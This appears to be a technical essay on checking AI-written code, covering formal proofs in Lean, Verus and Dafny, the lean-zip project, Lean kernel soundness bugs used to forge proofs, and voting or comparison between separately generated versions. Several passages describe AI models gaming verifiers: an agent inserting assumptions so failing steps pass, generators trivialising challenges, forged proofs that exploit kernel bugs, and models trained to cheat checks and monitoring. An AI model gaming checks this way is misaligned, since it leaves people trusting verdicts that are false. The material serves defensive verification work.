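This division of labour suits a language model, because finding a proof may take many failed attempts, none of which the receiver has to see. The checks that Serbanuta and colleagues imposed on their agents are a modern version of it. The agent could fill in the proof but could not change any character of the theorem or the translated code. Lean had to report that the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, which ruled out the command that lets a user skip a proof. The researchers then re-checked every accepted proof in a clean copy of the project.

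### How often models succeed

Success rates depend on what a model is given and how many attempts it gets. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write verified code from formal specifications. They succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. The table shows later results on VeriContest, where the full task is to write the specification, the code and the proof.

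| Task and model | Input | Allowance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task, GPT-5.5 | English description | One attempt | 5.51% |
| Whole task, seven agents running Claude Opus 4.7 | English description | Repairs after failed proofs | 7.79% |
| Proof only, GPT-5.5 | Specification and code | One attempt | 13.82% |
| Proof only, GPT-5.5, 200 problems | Specification and code | Ten rounds of repair | 48.5% |
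| Proof only, Claude Opus 5.5 in Lean | Specification and code | Up to 40 checks per theorem | 100% |

The whole-task results in the table cover only the problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. GPT-5.5 scores 6.76% across all problems in the benchmark's current version. The seven-agent pipeline's lead over GPT-5.5 doesn't show that the pipeline is a better method, because the pipeline could repair its work and GPT-5.5 could not. Vempaty and colleagues, who built the pipeline, say the budgets were not matched. Claude Opus 4.7 alone scored 1.88% with a single attempt.

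Error messages help much more than extra attempts. On the 200-problem subset, ten independent attempts raised GPT-5.5's success on proofs from 10.5% to 20.5%, while ten rounds of repair raised it from 14.5% to 48.5%.

Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems, 71% of them at the first official check. It could run Lean freely between checks, so the 71% is not a single-attempt rate. Serbanuta and colleagues make the verifier they used, but they also had the model write ordinary Verus proofs for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 49 of them in up to ten rounds. The model may have seen some of the Verus proofs, which had been public since May, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before.

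Cheaper models can do much of this work. In another run, GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first and proved 1,146, and Opus 5.5 proved the other 179. The run cost at least $643, compared with $1,792 for Opus 5.5 alone. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar success rate in Dafny, where an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the missing proof hints for 725 of 782 existing programs.

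Larger projects are harder because a proof may depend on many *lemmas*, smaller facts that need proofs of their own. *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simple function that checks whether a list is sorted and contains no value more than twice. Its original proof uses 17 lemmas. The researchers removed the lemmas from six verified Rust projects and gave agents a budget of $5 per attempt to complete the proofs. The best agent proved 52 of 60 sampled targets without any of the original lemmas.

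Each target also has easier versions, made by restoring part of its proof, and the same agent could reliably solve an estimated 35% of all the versions. That is much lower than 52 out of 60 because the agent did poorly on the longest targets, and a few long targets account for most of the versions, while most targets need few lemmas. One target alone accounts for 894 of the 2,784 versions.

Writing the specification remains a bottleneck even for models that write proofs well. Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct formal specification for each of 500 issues in real Python projects, and the share it resolved rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. When the model wrote the specifications itself, it did no better than without them. About half of its specifications failed an audit, usually because they covered only part of the required behaviour.

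### lean-zip

zlib is a C library for compressing data that countless systems use. At the organisation that develops Lean, Kim Morrison had Claude convert it to Lean with little human guidance. According to *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, Claude wrote a readable version, ran the library's existing tests on it, and then proved theorems about it. The main one is a round-trip theorem:

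For any data smaller than one gigabyte and any compression level, decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

The one-gigabyte limit made the proof easier, but the compression format doesn't require it. Slides that Lean's developers presented in June 2026 give a later version that replaces the limit with a maximum output size chosen by the user. The theorem covers all data up to that size.

The theorem rules out any loss of data, but it would also hold for a program that compresses nothing. If compress and decompress both returned their input unchanged, decompressing the output of compress would still return the original data. The theorem would also hold if both functions used a private format that no other program could read, because it concerns only data that lean-zip itself has compressed.

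Requiring the compressed data always to be shorter would make the specification impossible to meet. There are 2<sup>n</sup> possible inputs of n bits but only 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 shorter outputs, so at least two inputs would share an output, and the decompressor could not recover both. A reasonable specification could instead limit how much the data may grow and require the decompressor to follow the published format for every input. The existing tests provide some evidence about the format, and running the program on typical files would show how much space it saves.

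*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a Claude agent attacked lean-zip. The agent received the code without its theorems and documentation, so that it would not give up on code it knew to be verified. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 runs. It found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere.

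One fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, but calculated the sum in 64-bit arithmetic. For the largest possible n, 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime would then reserve 23 bytes and allow the program to read far more data into that space. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the fault, which affected every version of Lean released up to then.

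The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had verified. It used the size stated in the file without checking it, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard unzip program checks the stated size against the file first.

The absence of memory faults is impressive for a compression library, but the round-trip theorem probably contributed little to it. Lean prevents most memory errors in ordinary code, whether or not anyone has proved a theorem about it. The unverified archive code, for example, crashed when memory ran out but didn't corrupt memory by itself. The theorem guarantees that decompressing compressed data returns the original, which a test for memory faults barely checks.

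### A Zstandard decompressor

ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a smaller project, a decompressor in Lean for the newer Zstandard format. Part of the format relies on a table of states. Each state stands for a symbol, and it gives a starting number and a count of bits to read. Adding the value of those bits to the starting number gives the next state. Several language models were able to prove four properties of the function that builds the table, in about 20 minutes:

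- The table has the right size.
- Each symbol has the number of states that its probability requires.
- Reading the bits always leads to a valid state.
- For each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

lean-zip's theorem covers a complete round trip, whereas these properties cover one component of a decompressor that has no matching compressor. They do describe that component closely, and a function that merely returned its input would fail them. But they don't fully determine the table. The Zstandard standard also fixes which positions belong to which symbol, and a table with a different arrangement could have all four properties and still decode real files into nonsense. The author also checked the function against the standard's three sample tables, and those tests can catch a wrong arrangement.

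The models had to change the code to make the proof manageable, and the finished decompressor runs ten times slower than the standard tool. The author calls it a toy, so its speed is not a fair measure of how fast verified code runs.

### OpenAI's mathematics papers

Lean can check a mathematical paper the same way it checks a program. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project. If a paper has a complete Lean proof, a reader can let Lean's kernel check the argument and concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the claim in the text. Readers have to check every step of the other papers themselves.

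A complete Lean proof can't establish a false theorem unless the checker is faulty. If the sign error made the withdrawn results false, those papers either lacked a complete Lean proof or had one for a different statement.

### Cost

Proof used to take too much work for ordinary software. According to ImperialViolet, the team behind seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C. A proof now costs about a dollar. For a short function, that makes cost a weak objection, because a developer's time to review the same code would cost more. Cost is a stronger objection for large systems. On an earlier benchmark drawn from real Rust projects, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 93.9% of the tasks at an average cost of $13.65 each, even with the lemmas supplied.

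### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the properties that somebody stated. A function that has been proved to terminate may still take too long to be useful. It may also have effects that its postcondition doesn't cover, such as sending a copy of the data to another computer. Lean offers some protection against such effects, because a function's type shows whether it can use files or the network. The type of lean-zip's compression function allows neither, so the function couldn't leak data unless it called code in another language.

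The stated properties may also misrepresent the request. Shashank tested AI-written assertions on four hardware designs, and relying on them would have certified as met 23% of the requirements that the designs violated. In another of his examples, a shop offers free delivery from $50 and requires that adding an item never lower the total. With delivery at $4.99, a $49.99 basket costs $54.98 and a $50 basket costs $50, so no program can obey both rules. Three models detected the conflict, and each resolved it differently and passed between 134 and 745 tests of its own. Formalising both rules exposes the conflict before anyone writes the code, but only the shop can decide which rule to relax.

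Specifications often omit timing. For example, a password check might compare letters from left to right and stop at the first wrong one. It returns the right answer for every input, so it satisfies any postcondition about its result. But it takes slightly longer when more of the opening letters are right, so an attacker who can measure the difference can guess the password one letter at a time. Finding a password of eight lowercase letters would take at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, instead of up to about 209 billion.

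*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* argues that a proof can rule out leaks such as an encryption library's running time depending on its secret key. The proof has to cover the machine instructions, because a compiler can introduce a leak that the source code didn't have. Proving the absence of such leaks is harder than proving facts about a program's results. An attempt described on ImperialViolet to prove that machine-level code matched functions written in Lean succeeded only for tiny functions.

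The system around the verified code can fail too, as lean-zip's runtime and archive parser did. With existing software, the boundary between what is and isn't verified is especially complicated. Ma and colleagues worked with Python projects, but their proofs cover separate versions of the changed code, written in a form that a verifier can handle. The proofs assume how the functions called by the new code behave, and the researchers tested those assumptions with generated inputs. They also compared the verified version with the real Python function on at least 100,000 inputs per issue. For two of their three verifiers, an AI agent first had to translate the verified version back into Python, and they call that translation the weakest link. A generator that writes new code directly in Dafny, Lean or the part of Rust that Verus supports avoids the gap between the verified version and the real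 code, though the compiler and runtime must still be trusted.

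## Whether the proof checker can be relied on

A formal proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. If a checker accepts even one false statement, a generator can use that statement to prove that any program meets any specification, because anything follows from a contradiction.

### Why the verdict belongs in a small kernel

Most of a proof assistant like Lean exists to help people and models find proofs. Its tactics, for instance, are programs that search for the steps. A bug in a tactic does little harm, because the tactic has to write out the proof it found and the kernel checks every step. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, illustrates this in *Lean* (2026) with the statement that 3 is odd. To prove it, a tactic must supply a whole number k for which 3 = 2k + 1. If it supplies 2, the kernel works out that 2 × 2 + 1 is 5 and rejects the proof.

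Dafny has no small proof-checking kernel, so its results depend on several large pieces of software. Dafny translates the program and specification into a simpler language, a tool called Boogie derives the conditions to prove, and the solver Z3 checks whether they hold. A bug at any of these stages can let an incorrect program pass.

Even a small kernel depends on other software. Lean's official kernel uses an outside library for arithmetic on very large numbers, and old versions of that library could make Lean accept incorrect results in rare cases. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) records that Lean now requires a newer version.

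### Lean's four checks

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four increasingly strict checks. It distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes, from malicious code that exploits bugs or misleads the user, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious code.

The weakest check is to look for two blue check marks, which appear in the editor beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. They rule out an unfinished proof of that theorem and accidental bugs in the tactics. But a theorem still gets its check marks if it relies on a lemma that uses Lean's `sorry` command in place of a proof. The reader has to trust that every imported file contains only finished proofs and adds no false axioms.

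The next check is to have Lean list every axiom behind the theorem, including those used by its lemmas. Skipped proofs and added assumptions appear in the list as axioms beyond the three standard ones. This would expose an agent that, like the one mentioned earlier, makes failing steps pass by inserting an assumption. The check still depends on the imported code being trustworthy, because Lean files can contain *metaprograms*, code that runs while Lean processes the file, and a metaprogram can register a theorem without sending it to the kernel.

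The tool lean4checker deals with that trick by reading the stored proofs after the build and rechecking them with the kernel. It also catches bugs in how Lean tracks what it has checked, for example when it processes several proofs in parallel. However, it doesn't validate the format of the stored files, so an attacker could corrupt them. It also can't help if a metaprogram has tampered with the computer during the build or changed what the theorem means. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) explains that Lean code can redefine the notation for theorems, so a line that looks like the right theorem may state something else.

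The strictest check guards against this by having the person who checks the proof write the statement. They put it in a file called the challenge, and the generator submits another file with the same statement and a proof. As the documentation for Lean's *Comparator* describes, the tool builds both files in a sandbox, which prevents code in them from altering the rest of the computer, and exports the results as plain data. It then checks three things outside the sandbox:

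- The definitions used in the statement are the same in both files.
- The proof uses only permitted axioms.
- The kernel accepts the proof.

A generator that redefines "sorted" to make its theorem easier would fail the first of these tests. The verdict still depends on the sandbox, the operating system, the kernel and the statement in the challenge. The checker must also not have compiled the submitted file before, because code in that file could have altered the challenge. An optional setting also runs the proof through nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust, so a false proof would have to pass both kernels.

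The manual suggests that comparator is needed only in high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes. But its own definition of malicious code implies that comparator should be used for every AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed.

Comparator also can't repair a weak specification. A challenge may leave a definition blank for the generator to fill in, which is one way to request a program together with its proof. According to the documentation, generators can game many such challenges. In its example, the generator is supposed to settle whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false by supplying a statement and proving it equivalent to the hypothesis. The generator can supply the hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial.

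### Faults that AI models helped to find

In 2026 AI models helped people find seven faults in the kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, and a series of faults in Lean's. On 22 July Lean's developers released a fix for a Lean kernel fault that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), exploiting it required a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, so the fault did not affect comparator.

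More fixes followed within weeks. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists twelve changes from this work, including Hulin's. Five of them removed definite ways to prove a false theorem, two of which also worked against comparator when it ran only the official kernel. The other changes were mostly precautions.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more routes, which he had found with the company's internal models. Two were in the kernel, and the third was in the Lean runtime, where the lean-zip experiment had already found a different memory fault. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) stresses that all three need deliberately constructed input. A generator is very unlikely to produce such input by accident. The faults matter much more if the generator is optimising for a passing verdict, since finding one would let it pass every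 proof task it receives.

September's release also repaired a fault outside the kernel. Lean can speed up a long calculation in a proof by running compiled code and accepting the result as an axiom. For one function that extracts part of a text, the compiled code and the logical definition gave different answers in an extreme case. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, used this contradiction to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. The editor showed its blue check marks, but the proof's list of axioms included one besides the standard three.

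An extra axiom of this kind adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base. It also prevents lean4checker and comparator from checking the proof, because neither has access to the compiler. The person setting the task can avoid both problems by permitting only the three standard axioms. A proof that uses such an axiom isn't necessarily wrong, because some reputable tactics use the same shortcut.

### The Collatz "disproof"

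The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians have been trying to settle the conjecture for nearly a century.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI help. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, another proof checker. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a bug in the kernel and reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to check one part of certain data type definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but it didn't verify one of the names that can appear there. Whoever or whatever constructed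 the proof put an expression in the part that the official kernel didn't check, and chose one that nanoda would accept.

None of the manual's four checks would have stopped a proof of this kind. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used the same fault in the official kernel to prove that 0 = 1. Lean listed no axioms for the proof, and the proof also passed when he replayed it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) confirms that the fault could be exploited through comparator too. Turning on the nanoda option would have helped only with an up-to-date copy. The version that accepted the disproof lacked the fix for a bug Jeremy Chen had reported, which came out a week before Gopinathan's report.

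Given the timing, the AI model may have read about the nanoda bug. Kumar can't rule this out but thinks the timing was a coincidence. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs, so several people found them at about the same time.

According to a comment published with *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar used the bug as a cheeky way to launch a company, and anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could find the trick. He was not trying to pass off a false result. A disproof of a famous conjecture also invites suspicion, but someone given a false proof that a payroll function rounds correctly would have no such reason to doubt it and might never look beyond the checker's verdict.

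### Whether several kernels are safer than one

In March 2026 de Moura argued that an attacker would have to defeat all of Lean's kernels at once. Lean's June 2026 slides make the related claim that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Four months after de Moura made his argument, the Collatz proof defeated two kernels at once.

After the case, De Moura holds that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the proof needed a separate bug in each implementation, but that users must keep both up to date. He is right that two kernels are harder to fool than one. But the kernels are public, so a generator can try a forged proof on all of them in private and submit it only once it passes. The chance that two kernels fail on the same ordinary proof is therefore a poor measure of how well they resist this kind of search.

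One of the faults that OpenAI reported in August is stronger evidence against relying on two kernels. The official kernel and nanoda accepted the same bogus proof, apparently because both contained the same mistake. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, a third kernel, didn't have that bug. In the Collatz case, however, lean4lean shared the official kernel's bug because its author had carried over that part of the design. The next section examines other reasons that independently written programs can fail together.

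Nanoda did better on the other two faults from OpenAI. It rejected both forged proofs based on one fault, and the other, a runtime fault, didn't affect it because it doesn't use the Lean runtime. A second kernel is therefore well worth running, since it would have stopped some of the attacks found in 2026.

It is also cheap to run. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of rival kernels, estimates that the official kernel needs about 34 minutes of computing time to check Lean's main mathematics library. Nanoda needs 16 minutes, and the fastest entry needs about one. In late November 2026 the arena had 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program, in languages as different as Rust, Haskell and COBOL. It gave each of them 97 invalid proofs:

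| Result on the invalid proofs | Entries |
|---|---|
| Rejected all 97 | 15 |
| Accepted none, but failed to give a verdict on some | 12 |
| Accepted at least one | 9 |

The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean were among the 15. This shows that they now handle the tricks in the test set, many of them known from earlier bugs, but not how they would handle a new one. The arena also tests only how a kernel handles an exported proof, so it would not detect an attack on the sandbox or the files. For that reason, Breitner (2026) called it "only one puzzle piece" when he described it in January.

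### Faster repairs, verified kernels and smaller kernels

Lean's developers repair faults quickly. De Moura's team proposed a fix for the Collatz bug one hour after Gopinathan reported it. The text function's memory problem was fixed about three hours after Trail of Bits filed its report, and the remaining mismatch was fixed five days after the report. But the Collatz bug was in every earlier version of Lean 4, and a quick fix doesn't help someone who accepted a false proof before anyone knew about the bug. Brossard recommends running existing proofs through the repaired kernel. Storing proofs is useful for this reason, because the recipient can check them again years later without needing anything from the generator.

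De Moura expects the faults to continue because AI models are so good at exploiting kernel bugs. Brossard quotes him as writing, "This is going to keep happening". A more lasting remedy would be to prove that the kernel itself is correct. Mario Carneiro and others are trying to do this for lean4lean, using Lean. Their work does not yet fully cover inductive types, the kind of data type definition that the Collatz proof exploited. Candle, which Kumar co-authored, is a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light, but it uses a simpler logic than Lean's and can't check Lean proofs directly.

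Another remedy is to give the kernel less to do. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, criticises how much Lean's kernel contains. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, acknowledges that Isabelle has had such bugs too, but the two designs differ in a way that matters for the Collatz case. Lean's kernel has complicated built-in rules for inductive types. In Isabelle's main logic, code outside the kernel constructs such types from simpler definitions, and the kernel checks the construction. If that code has a bug, the construction should fail, whereas a bug in Lean's built-in rules can produce a false theorem.

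Lean can't easily adopt Isabelle's design now, because Lean's libraries depend on the existing rules. But Breitner has written a checker, lean-inductive-models, that translates Lean's inductive types into simpler forms and checks the result. It rejected both of the forged proofs that nanoda rejected, and it doesn't rely on the complicated rules where several of the faults occurred.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a $256 bet between its two authors, Max and Thomas, on whether an AI-generated Lean proof will pass comparator within a year and then withstand at least 48 hours of expert discussion before anyone finds the flaw. Max expects it to happen. AI companies have good reason to train models to produce proofs that Lean accepts, and models trained against a check often learn to cheat it. A model trained to fool both the kernel and the company's monitoring might also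 be good at fooling people.

Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, also expects more kernel faults, but he thinks experts will spot the forgeries sooner. They can load the exported proof without running any of the generator's code, then inspect it in many ways. The Collatz proof fails one of the simplest inspections, which is to write its faulty definition as ordinary Lean source code. Lean then reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Thomas worries more about small tricks hidden in enormous proofs, since a model can produce millions of lines.

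That favours small artifacts, whose proofs may be only about a hundred lines long. A checker can ban metaprograms from such a proof, which would have blocked the Collatz trick, and can also run held-out tests on the program. Even if a forged proof passes every kernel, it doesn't change what the program returns in those tests.

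## Generating the artifact again and comparing the versions

One way to check a program is to compare its output with that of a second program written from the same requirement. If the two should return the same answer but don't, at least one is wrong, and the comparison shows this even when the right answer is unknown. Getting a second version used to mean paying another programmer, but now it takes only one more request to a language model.

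In the delivery-fee example, suppose one version of the code waives the $4 fee for orders of $50 or more, and another waives it only for orders over $50. They disagree only on an order of exactly $50, where the first returns $0 and the second returns $4. The checker then rereads the requirement and sees that the fee should be $0.

### The procedure

1. Finish the requirement, and decide which differences between outputs matter.
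2. Give the requirement to a different model in a new session, without the first version, its tests or any notes about it.
3. Repeat with other models if the budget allows.
4. Run each version on some cases with known answers, and discard any version that fails.
5. Run the remaining versions on the same inputs, including boundary values and as many random inputs as practical.
6. Investigate every disagreement, and compare again on new inputs after each repair.

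The new versions must be generated from the requirement because a model that rewrites an existing program will probably keep that program's faults. If the first version contains the condition "more than $50", a faithful translation into another language will contain it too. Borrowing a design has the same effect, as in the Collatz case, where a third Lean kernel shared the official kernel's bug.

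When two versions disagree, one may be wrong, both may be wrong in different ways, or the requirement may allow either answer. A majority vote can't reliably show which, because most versions may share a misreading. The checker should also avoid repairing one version by copying code from another, because that would make the two more alike and their agreement on later inputs weaker evidence that they are correct.

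### Voting and comparison

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed *N-version programming* in 1978 to keep a system working despite faults. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side in daily use, and a voting component passes on the output that most of them return. With three versions, one can fail without affecting the result.

Comparing two versions is enough to detect a fault, but a disagreement doesn't show which version is right, so the user needs something safe to do when it happens. Knight and Leveson describe two systems of this kind in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects and the crew relies on backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg,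 the signals turn red when two programs disagree.

Some systems have no safe fallback when versions disagree, so Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, count a vote without a correct majority as a failure even if the system notices the problem. But someone deciding whether to accept an artifact can always safely hold off on using it, so comparison suits checking better than voting does. If two of three versions share a fault, a vote returns the wrong answer, but a comparison still shows the disagreement.

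### Disagreement as a measure of error

The rate at which versions disagree also gives a minimum for how often the generator is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, derive it for programs that one model writes separately for the same task. Let e be the probability that such a program returns a wrong output on a typical input, and d the probability that two such programs return different outputs. When the outputs differ, at least one is wrong. The first is wrong with probability e and so is the second, so the probability that at least one is wrong can't exceed 2e. Therefore

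d ≤ 2e, so e ≥ d/2.

If the programs disagree on 10% of inputs, the model's programs must be wrong on at least 5% on average. But a low disagreement rate doesn't guarantee a low error rate, because programs that all contain the same mistake can agree on every input and be wrong on all of them.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task, which the researchers ran on 1,000 generated inputs. Among the tasks where they found wrong outputs, the programs disagreed on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval, so comparing the programs missed about a third of the tasks with errors.

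Agreement made errors less likely, but not rare. The average error rate was 30% across all MBPP tasks and 19% across those where the programs agreed. For HumanEval, the rates were 11% and 5%. Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the benchmarks, since a task description can be ambiguous or its reference solution wrong.

Adding versions helped expose errors much more than adding inputs did. For programs written by GPT-4o, the table shows what share of the tasks with errors were exposed by disagreement between versions.

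| Programs per task | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% |
| 10 | 72% | 70% |
| 50 | 81% | 82% |

Raising the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 increased the MBPP figure only from 68% to 74%. Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, had a larger effect. Raising it from 0.2 to 1 increased the figure from 54% to 81%, presumably because the programs became more varied.

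The method raises no false alarms if each input has only one correct output. If the requirement allows several, for example by leaving open the order of customers of the same age, the comparison has to ignore the differences that the requirement permits.

If the versions agree on 3,000 random inputs, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that they disagree on less than 0.1% of such inputs. Their error rate could still be higher, because the versions can share errors. Knight and Leveson point out that researchers in two earlier experiments treated an output as correct whenever two versions agreed, so they might never have noticed an error that both versions shared.

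### The gain from voting if failures were independent

How much should several versions help? Suppose three versions each fail on a fraction p of inputs, and that a failure in one makes a failure in the others neither more nor less likely. The probability that all three fail on an input is p³. The probability that a particular pair fails while the third succeeds is p²(1 − p), and there are three pairs. A majority therefore fails with probability

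3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If p = 0.01, the vote fails with probability 0.000298, about 1/34 as often as a single version. If p = 0.001, the probability is about 0.000003, less than 1/300 of the single-version rate. Voting makes no difference when p is one half, and above that it makes failure more likely.

In theory, three ordinary programs can form a very reliable system. If each version fails on one in 100,000 inputs and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in ten billion. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can confirm independence at such low failure rates, and that the arguments for assuming it are weak. There are also good reasons to expect that the failures are not independent.

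### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Imagine everyone who might write the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose version would fail on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the failure rate of a typical version. Two versions picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so the probability that both fail on a random input is the average of θ². By the definition of variance,

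average of θ² = p² + variance of θ.

If two versions each fail on a random input with probability p, and their failures are independent, both fail on that input with probability p². When some inputs are harder than others, the probability is p² plus the variance of the failure probability across inputs. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice two versions will fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the programmers never speak to each other.

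Suppose that 40% of programmers write versions that fail on any given input in one half of the inputs, and 60% write versions that fail on any given input in the other half. An average version then fails on 50% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 25% of inputs. The actual figure is 26%, the average of 16% (0.4²) and 36% (0.6²).

The difference is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated. If one input in a thousand causes half of all versions to fail and the rest cause no failures, p is 0.0005. Two versions that failed independently would fail together on one input in four million, but these fail together on one in four thousand.

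Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs in which a typical version fails on about two inputs in 10,000 and no input is handled wrongly by more than 10% of the programmers. A majority vote among five versions reduces failures by about two orders of magnitude, while the formula that assumes versions fail independently predicts a reduction of more than five. If most programmers get an input wrong, adding versions makes the vote more likely to be wrong on that input. For example, if 60% get it wrong, a vote among three versions is wrong about 65% of the time.

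Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with real programs in an experiment published in full in 1986. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program that decided from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program evaluated 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and returned 241 true-or-false values. Every version passed 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs.

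Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if the failures had been independent. On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed together.

The shared faults were subtle, and Knight and Leveson don't attribute them to the requirement. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons give the same result in exact arithmetic, but the program had to compare numbers with limited precision, so borderline cases came out wrong. Other programmers forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is 0. One version with that mistake failed on 231 inputs and another on only 37, because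 the rest of their code differed.

Voting still helped. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) compares single versions with every possible triple of these programs. The average single version failed on 698 inputs per million and the average triple on 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the triples would have averaged about one failure per million. Part of the apparent benefit of voting came from outvoting the single worst version. With that version excluded, the averages were 354 and 32, an 11-fold improvement.

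### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same missile requirement to five AI agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, with 23 models between them. They asked each model for three versions, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case screen like the original one. Most of the others produced no program or crashed.

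On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 would be expected if the versions had failed independently. Nearly all of these shared failures had the same cause. In each of the three languages, two or more versions failed together on 419 inputs.

The cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right test uses the smallest circle that contains all three, but many versions used the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has the first two points at opposite ends of a diameter, so its radius is 5. The circumcircle has radius 13. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but the faulty code reports that they don't.

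Versions written by a different agent or in a different language often still contained this mistake. In 158 pairs of versions from different agent systems, both versions failed on some inputs, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Codex was the only system whose accepted versions never failed.

Another disagreement came from an ambiguity in the requirement, which was to test whether an angle differs from 180 degrees by more than a small margin. It didn't specify which side to measure the angle from. The reference program checked whether the angle was below 180 degrees minus the margin, while versions by Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether 360 degrees minus the angle was above 180 degrees plus the margin. These tests are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the comparison function supplied with the requirement ignores small relative differences, so the tests sometimes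 gave different results. A checker would need to clarify the requirement before repairing any code.

Ron and colleagues also took a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible triples of versions. The mean number of failures per million fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for triples. They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful strategy.

A calculation that is not in the paper, but uses its published figures, shows where the 131 comes from. Suppose 18 of the 48 versions share the fault on the 419 inputs. The vote goes wrong on those inputs if at least two of the three versions have the fault. There are 153 ways to choose two of the 18, each with 30 possible sound partners, and 816 ways to choose three of the 18:

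153 × 30 + 816 = 5,406 triples.

If each of these fails on 419 inputs and the others never fail, the mean is 5,406 × 419 / 17,296, or about 131. So the shared fault accounts for nearly all the failures that remain after voting.

The mean of 387 failures for single versions is also misleading, because one program failed on 10,469 inputs. Without that program, the mean is about 173 for single versions and 123 for triples, so voting removes less than a third of the failures instead of two-thirds. As with the students' programs, much of the gain came from outvoting the worst version.

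The same arithmetic gives a better result for comparison. The table shows what happens on the 419 inputs in each kind of triple.

| Versions with the shared fault | Triples | Majority vote | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,060 | Right | All agree |
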